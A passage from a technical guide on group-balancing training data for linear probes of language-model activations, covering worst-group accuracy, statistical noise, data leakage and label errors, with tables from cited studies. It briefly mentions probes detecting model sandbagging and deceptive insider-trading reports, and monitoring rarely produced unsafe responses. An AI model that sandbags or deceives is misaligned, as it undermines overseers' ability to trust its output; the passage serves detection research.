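| All activation dimensions | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 14 or 15 chosen using labels from the test domain | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| 19 chosen by a language model from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |

Components chosen by variance performed far worse than the same number chosen by search on two datasets and matched them only on the third, where the ordinary probe already reached 0.874. Choosing the components that the role-playing probe weighted most heavily was no better than using all dimensions.

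Searching for the subsets required labelled examples from the test domain, so their scores are an upper bound. The third method needed no such examples. For each component, a language model read the role-playing examples with the highest and lowest values, described the contrast, and rated how likely it was to generalize. This closed 78% of the gap to the searched subset on insider trading reports but only 25% on sandbagging. The study used only one model and one training dataset, and it did not balance any groups.

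Kantamneni and colleagues report a similar effect with sparse autoencoder features. They used a language model to rank eight features per task by relevance. On two of the three tasks they tried, keeping only the top feature raised AUC on altered test data by 0.024 and 0.052. Reducing dimensions therefore helps most when the dimensions to keep are chosen using something other than variance, such as a description or labelled data from another domain.

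### A procedure for the 1,000-statement example

The following procedure compares a difference-in-means probe with averaged logistic probes, and uses all 1,000 statements for both fitting and selection.

1. Divide the statements into five folds, each with 90, 10, 10 and 90 statements from the four groups. Put a statement and its negation in the same fold, because they share nearly all their words.
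2. Set one fold aside. From the other four, which hold 360, 40, 40 and 360 statements, compute the four group means, the balanced $w$ and the midpoint.
3. Shuffle each majority group and divide it into nine blocks of 40. Combine one block from each majority group with all 80 minority statements, which gives nine balanced sets of 160.
4. Fit a logistic probe to each set at 12 penalties. For each penalty, average the nine weight vectors and the nine constants.
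5. Repeat the previous step with whitening. Estimate the shrunk variances on each set separately, and convert the weights back to the original coordinates before averaging.
6. Score the fold that was set aside, then rotate until every statement has been scored once.
7. For each logistic method, choose the penalty that gives the lowest loss on its worst group. Then compare the probes on worst-group accuracy.
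8. Refit the chosen probe on all 1,000 statements, with nine blocks of 50. If the library adds up losses, multiply $C$ by 0.8, because each set has grown from 160 statements to 200.

The procedure requires $5 \times 9 \times 12 = 540$ logistic fits, or 1,080 with whitening. Each fit is small. The $\ell_2$-penalized solution is always a linear combination of the training activations, so the 4,096 dimensions can be rotated into at most 160 coordinates without changing the result.

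Scoring each statement once gives 50 held-out statements per minority group instead of 10. A group accuracy near 90% then has a standard error of about 4 points, so a difference of two or three points between probes doesn't justify choosing the more complicated one. When the difference is that small, the difference-in-means probe is a good choice because it has nothing to tune.

Weighting all 1,000 statements can replace steps 3 and 4. This takes only 60 fits but makes the result more sensitive to the penalty.

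### Fewer than 20 minority statements

No weighting scheme can make up for the missing data when minority groups are very small. The next table repeats the difference-in-means calculation for minority groups of different sizes, using averaged group means and the same noise and separation as before.

| Statements in each minority group | Effective size, majority groups of 450 | Accuracy, majority groups of 450 | Accuracy, unlimited majority data |
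|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78 | 87.5% | 87.7% |
| 20 | 153 | 93.4% | 93.7% |
| 50 | 360 | 97.7% | 98.0% |
| 100 | 655 | 98.9% | 99.2% |

Adding ten statements to each minority group raises accuracy by about six points, while adding any amount of majority data raises it by 0.2 points. Writing those 20 statements is probably also less work than carefully searching over weights and penalties, and that search would have only two held-out statements per minority group in each fold.

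Each labelling mistake also matters more in a small, upweighted group. If a group of 10 statements has a quarter of the total weight, each statement has 2.5%. One mislabelled statement shifts the group's mean a tenth of the way toward the opposite label, so researchers should check every statement in such a group by hand.

The number of statements in a training set can overstate how much independent data it contains. Bonás and colleagues used a probe to choose which layer of each model to work on, and scored it on 2,560 responses per model. For Qwen3.5-9B, only two of those responses were unsafe, and both came from the same family of related requests. They warn that this makes the choice of layer less reliable. Similarly, twenty paraphrases of one negated statement would provide little more information than the statement alone.

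Writing new statements to balance polarity is easy, but adding examples is harder when the minority class is a behaviour the model rarely shows. Bakker and Louizos tried to get more unsafe responses by generating and labelling responses with one model, then choosing prompts so that up to 40% of the prompts had produced unsafe responses. But each monitored model wrote its own responses to those prompts, and most models still rarely produced unsafe ones.

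Bonás and colleagues instead ran a copy of each model compressed to 4-bit precision, which they expected to misbehave more often. They labelled the copy's responses and paired the labels with the original model's activations on the same requests. They report that this gave stable directions even with very few scenarios. However, the labels describe the copy's behaviour, so a probe trained on them should be tested on the original model's responses.

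## Checking whether the balancing worked

Balancing can fail without lowering the average score, and some mistakes even raise it. A researcher can catch the common failures with seven checks, in this order:

| Check | Failure it reveals |
|---|---|
| Score every group separately on held-out data | The probe still relies on the spurious feature |
| Compare differences between probes with their standard errors | One probe looks better by chance |
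| Find out which held-out score decided the settings | The chosen penalty suits only the majority groups |
| Look for copies and close variants across the split | The held-out score rewards memorization |
| Repeat the random draw | The result depends on one lucky subsample |
| Train on an unbalanced subset of the same size, and tune the plain probe equally well | The gain comes from dataset size or tuning |
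| Read the examples in each small group | Wrong labels receive large weights |

### Accuracy in each group

The Waterbirds results in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) show what successful balancing looks like. The paper reports accuracy on all four groups for two ResNet-50s, one trained with plain training and the other with upsampling by group.

| Group | Training images | Plain training | Upsampling by group |
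|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 99.7% | 96.8% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 77.8% | 89.7% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 57.3% | 85.8% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 93.6% | 91.9% |

The minority groups gained 12 and 28 points, and the majority groups lost two or three. Other patterns suggest that something went wrong. If all four groups get worse, the balanced set was probably too small. If both groups of true statements improve and both groups of false ones get worse, balancing may have changed only the constant $b$ and not the direction of $w$.

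The AUC between the two minority groups can settle the second case. In the truth example, this is the chance that a random true negated statement scores higher than a random false affirmative one. Changing $b$ doesn't affect it, and a probe that reads only polarity gets 0. Balancing also shifts the predicted probabilities to fit a population with equal groups, so they need recalibration before use on unbalanced data.

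### How far chance moves the minimum

An accuracy of $p$ measured on $n$ examples has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At 80% accuracy on 56 examples, that is 5.3 percentage points. Measured worst-group accuracy is also lower than the true value on average, because the minimum tends to come from a group whose measured accuracy is low by chance. The table shows an example where a probe has a true accuracy of 80% on each of four groups.

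| Held-out examples per group | Standard error of one group's accuracy | Average measured worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.6 points | 66.7% |
| 56 | 5.3 points | 74.4% |
| 180 | 3.0 points | 76.9% |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | 78.7% |

With four groups of 56 examples each, two equally good probes tested on separate data would typically differ by about four points in worst-group accuracy. With 16 groups of that size, the average worst-group accuracy would be about 70%, so scores from tests with different numbers of groups aren't comparable.

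*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) describes the same problem for gaps between groups, which look larger than they are when some groups are small. Bootstrapping (recomputing the score on resampled copies of the test set) doesn't solve it, because the intervals are based on a biased estimate and often miss the true gap. A simple remedy is to use half of the held-out data to find the worst group and the other half to measure its accuracy.

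Comparing two probes on the same statements removes some of the noise. Suppose one probe gets 43 of 50 true negated statements right and another gets 39. Suppose also that they disagree on six statements, and the first probe is right on five of those. If the probes were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur 22% of the time, so the difference of eight percentage points is weak evidence that the first probe is better.

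Repeating the random split many times gives more stable averages, but the splits share data and are not independent. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) handles this by subtracting the two methods' scores within each split and then using the corrected standard error

$$\sqrt{\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\right)S^2}$$

where $J$ is the number of splits and $S^2$ is the variance of the scores across splits. With 100 splits of 80% to 20%, this gives $0.51\,S$, five times the uncorrected $0.10\,S$. The correction is approximate, especially for a minimum over groups.

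### Choosing settings with few minority examples

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues argue that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it. They trained whole networks and averaged worst-group accuracy over the four benchmarks. Plain training reached 73.5% when group labels were used only to select the model. Group subsampling reached 68.4% when the model was selected by average accuracy, so that only training used group labels. The advantage of using group labels for selection is probably smaller for a linear probe, which has one penalty to choose instead of a whole network's several settings.

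Choosing a penalty by average accuracy fails when the held-out data are as skewed as the training data. Suppose 90% of the held-out examples are in the majority groups. One penalty gives a truth probe 88% accuracy in every group, and another gives 98% on the majority groups and 30% on the minority groups. The second has the higher average, 91.2%, so a researcher who looks only at the average would choose it.

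Average accuracy works much better as a check when the held-out groups are better balanced. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a version of their method that used no group labels for weighting or selection. On Waterbirds, where the validation backgrounds are balanced, its worst-group accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 90.9% with group labels.

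So some of the 50 statements in each minority group have to go to validation. In the earlier difference-in-means calculation, holding out 10 of them (and a fifth of the majority) lowers minority accuracy from 97.7% to 96.9%, and holding out half of every group lowers it to 94.5%. But holding out fewer statements makes the validation estimate noisier. For an accuracy near 95%, the standard error is about 7 points with 10 statements and about 4 with 25. The five-fold procedure described earlier avoids this tradeoff, and a difference-in-means probe needs only test data, not validation data.

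Worst-group scores can also be too noisy to tune on. *ShakyPrepend* (2026) compares selecting by overall loss with selecting by worst-group loss, using data designed so that a different solution minimizes each. Selecting by worst-group loss improved worst-group performance with 26,000 training points but was unreliable with 260. The paper recommends tuning on overall loss when validation data are limited.

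In the truth example, the overall loss would favour polarity, so the mean of the four group losses is a better compromise. Averaging over groups also reduces the noise in accuracy. With 50 held-out statements in each minority group, 450 in each majority group and 80% accuracy, the mean of the four group accuracies has a standard error of 2.1 points, against 5.7 for a single minority group. But good results in three groups can hide a bad result in the fourth. *Stylized Meta-Album* (Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues, 2025) proposes tuning on the average of the few lowest group accuracies when there are many groups. It reports that this gave better final worst-group accuracy in that setting.

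It also helps to ignore small differences between settings. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses a stopping rule that ignores drops from the best validation score so far unless they exceed 1.96 times the worst group's standard error. If the best penalty gets 86% on a minority group of 50, that margin is 9.6 points. Many penalties will then be tied, and a researcher can keep the strongest, which is the safe choice with balanced weights.

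The best penalty's score is too optimistic because the same data were used to choose that penalty. If 12 penalties were equally good and their scores independent, the best would look, on average, about 1.6 standard errors better than it is. Scores at neighbouring penalties are strongly correlated, so the actual bias is smaller, but the reported score should still come from other data. *Data leakage detection in machine learning code* calls the repeated use of test data for such decisions multi-test leakage. Nested cross-validation avoids it by choosing the penalty again inside each set of training folds. For the nine-block procedure with 12 penalties, this takes about 2,200 fits instead of 540. Writing a few dozen new statements per group for a separate test set may be easier.

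### Copies on both sides of the split

Upsampling must come after the data are split, so that copies of the same statement don't end up in both the training and held-out sets. Balancing the truth example by copying would turn each minority statement into nine rows. If those rows were then split 80/20 at random, the chance that a given held-out row had no copy in the training set would be $0.2^8$, or about three in a million. A probe that memorized every minority statement would score 100% on the held-out minority groups and still fail on new statements.

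Hammad and Rababah (2026), in *Domain-informed density extraction for robust mental health classification*, compared oversampling before and after the train/test split on long Reddit posts about mental health. Cutting the posts into chunks and oversampling the rare classes before the split gave a macro-F1 (a score from 0 to 1 that weights every class equally) of about 0.96. Splitting by post first and oversampling only the training part gave 0.67. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from copied examples and how much from chunks of the same post landing in both parts. Both matter for probes, since a probe trained on several tokens of each response can have tokens from the same response in both parts too.

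Each original text needs an identifier, so that a quick check can confirm that no identifier appears in both the training and test parts. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* extends this separation to every step of preprocessing and modelling. For probes, this means computing the means, whitening matrix and principal components from the training part alone.

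Subsampling makes no copies, and the discarded majority statements can be used for testing. In the truth example, this gives 400 extra test statements for each majority group, minus any that are negations or paraphrases of training statements. The extra statements don't reduce the uncertainty for the minority groups, where it is largest.

### Repeated draws and matched controls

Subsampling added little noise in the whole-network benchmarks, but refitted last layers can be less stable. In *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) compared a last layer fitted to one group-balanced subsample with the average of ten such layers, repeating each procedure ten times. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 84.1% for single subsamples, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points, and 87.3% for averages, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points.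 On Waterbirds and CivilComments, the two procedures gave nearly the same results.

With a standard deviation of 3.3 points, the best of ten single draws would score about 5 points above the mean. A researcher who tries several seeds and reports only one can therefore report a gain that is due only to chance. A linear probe takes little compute to train, so researchers can run ten or twenty draws and report the mean and standard deviation.

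Subsampling balances the data but also reduces their amount. To separate the two effects, one can train a plain probe on a random subset that is the same size as the balanced one but keeps the original proportions. For the truth example, this subset has 200 statements, in groups of 90, 10, 10 and 90. The table extends the earlier difference-in-means calculation to this control.

| Training set | Minority accuracy | Majority accuracy | Average accuracy on skewed held-out data |
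|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 statements | 66% | more than 99.9% | 96.6% |
| Unbalanced subset of 200 | 62% | 99.7% | 95.9% |
| Balanced subset of 200 | 95% | 95% | 95.1% |

Here, losing data lowers accuracy on the minority groups by 4 points, and balancing raises it by 33. Average accuracy falls at each step, so on its own it would suggest that balancing did harm. The control matches the balanced subset only in total size. The balanced subset has 50 statements in each minority group and the unbalanced one has 10, so part of the gain comes from the extra minority statements.

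The control is most informative when the unbalanced subset also beats the full dataset on the worst group, because balance can't explain that improvement. The most likely cause is that the penalty is relatively stronger on a smaller dataset, as happens with libraries that sum the losses. For reweighting, a similar control shuffles the weights among the examples. In the truth example, 100 random statements would get a weight of 5 and the others 0.56, which keeps the effective size at 360 but removes the balance.

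The plain probe needs as much tuning as the balanced one. On Waterbirds, Jo and colleagues list 90.9% for their own method and 62.6% for plain training, a gain of 28 points. The gain is only about 5 points against the 85.5% that Youbi Idrissi and colleagues got from tuned plain training. Jo and colleagues took baseline scores from the original papers wherever they could, so the methods they compared weren't all tuned equally.

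### Wrong group labels

Errors in group labels usually affect small groups the most. In the truth example, a script that mislabels the polarity of 10% of statements would label 45 of the 450 true affirmative statements as negated, and would correctly label 45 of the 50 true negated statements. Half of the 90 true statements labeled as negated would then actually be affirmative.

Balanced weights then give each statement in this group a weight of 2.78 instead of 5. Half of the group's total weight goes to affirmative statements, and the real minority groups get 26% of the weight across the whole training set instead of 50%. Stromberg and colleagues' formula gives the same figure for subsampling. The table shows how quickly the balance is lost.

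| Wrong polarity labels | Size of each supposed minority group | Real minority statements in it | Real minority share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 100% | 50% |
| 1% | 54 | 92% | 46% |
| 5% | 70 | 68% | 34% |
| 10% | 90 | 50% | 26% |
| 20% | 130 | 31% | 17% |

At 50% label noise, the labels are random and the share is back to 10%, as in plain training. Stromberg and colleagues prove that, in a model with unlimited data and a squared loss, worst-group accuracy declines in the same way, and subsampling and weighting do equally badly.

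They then flipped some of the spurious-feature labels and refitted the last layers of trained networks, tuning the penalty on data with correct labels. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent, with subsampling before the slash and weighting after it.

| Wrong group labels | CelebA | MultiNLI | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 86.1 / 86.1 | 73.2 / 74.3 | 92.1 / 90.9 | 80.7 / 81.1 |
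| 5% | 84.1 / 82.6 | 68.0 / 69.2 | 91.7 / 91.0 | 80.4 / 81.0 |
| 10% | 83.0 / 82.4 | 65.9 / 66.2 | 92.1 / 91.0 | 81.1 / 80.9 |
| 20% | 78.8 / 78.7 | 65.3 / 65.9 | 92.4 / 90.9 | 81.3 / 80.7 |

On MultiNLI, wrong labels for 10% of examples removed nearly all of the benefit of balancing, since a refit without balancing scores 65.4%. CelebA kept much more of the benefit because a refit without balancing scores only 44.3% there. Results on Waterbirds and CivilComments hardly changed, because the Waterbirds refitting data already had balanced backgrounds and the main imbalance in CivilComments is between the classes, which errors in the identity labels don't affect.

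Stromberg and colleagues also tried ignoring the group labels. They fitted a first probe with a strong L1 penalty, treated the examples it got wrong as the minority, and upweighted those in a second probe. The second probe reached 83.5% on CelebA and 68.5% on MultiNLI, beating both balancing methods once 10% of the group labels were wrong. Tuning still required a correctly labelled held-out set.

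Kumar argues that wrongly upweighting a majority example does much less harm than missing a minority one. In the supporting experiment, a detector flagged 462 Waterbirds training images as minority, but only 169 were. Upsampling the flagged images still reached a worst-group accuracy of 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true groups and 57.3% for plain training. This was a single run on one dataset.

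In the truth example, however, labeling majority statements as minority harms balance more than missing minority statements. If the script's only error is to label 45 statements from each majority group as minority, the real minority share falls to 26%. If its only error is to miss 5 statements in each minority group, the share stays at about 50%. Kumar's result is better explained by the benefit of partial balance. The flags raised waterbirds on land from 5% to about 26% of the weight on waterbirds, which was apparently enough for most of the gain.

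Wrong group labels in the held-out data can hide a probe's failure on a minority group. With errors in 10% of polarity labels, a probe that reads only polarity scores 50% on the statements labeled as true and negated, even though it gets every statement that really belongs to that group wrong. A researcher with 50 statements in each supposed minority group can check the labels by reading them all in a few minutes.

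### Wrong class labels

An error in the truth label does more harm, because it also puts the statement in the wrong group. A true affirmative statement mislabeled as false joins the small group of false affirmative statements, where it gets a large weight and trains the probe to give the wrong answer. If 10% of the truth labels are wrong, the mislabeled statements receive 26% of the total weight after balancing. On Waterbirds, the same error rate would put about 350 landbirds in the group of waterbirds on land, alongside about 50 actual waterbirds.

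Jo and colleagues measured how randomly flipped class labels affect whole networks. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 90.6% with no flipped labels to 72.9% with 10% flipped and 52.2% with 30%. Automatic feature reweighting, which upweights examples that the first network gets wrong, fell from 88.3% to 58.7% with 10% of labels flipped, because many of those examples are mislabelled.

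They also put label errors only in the minority groups. A method that corrects labels by comparing them with those of similar examples fell from 88.1% to 7.5% as the error rate in those groups rose from 10% to 60%. Their own method, which gives more weight to training images that resemble a small set of correctly labeled validation images, fell only from 90.0% to 78.3%. These results are averages of three runs, and nobody else seems to have replicated them yet. Their method did nearly as well with about 60 validation images as with 599 (89.8% against 90.9%), so a small set with carefully checked labels may be enough to guide the weighting.
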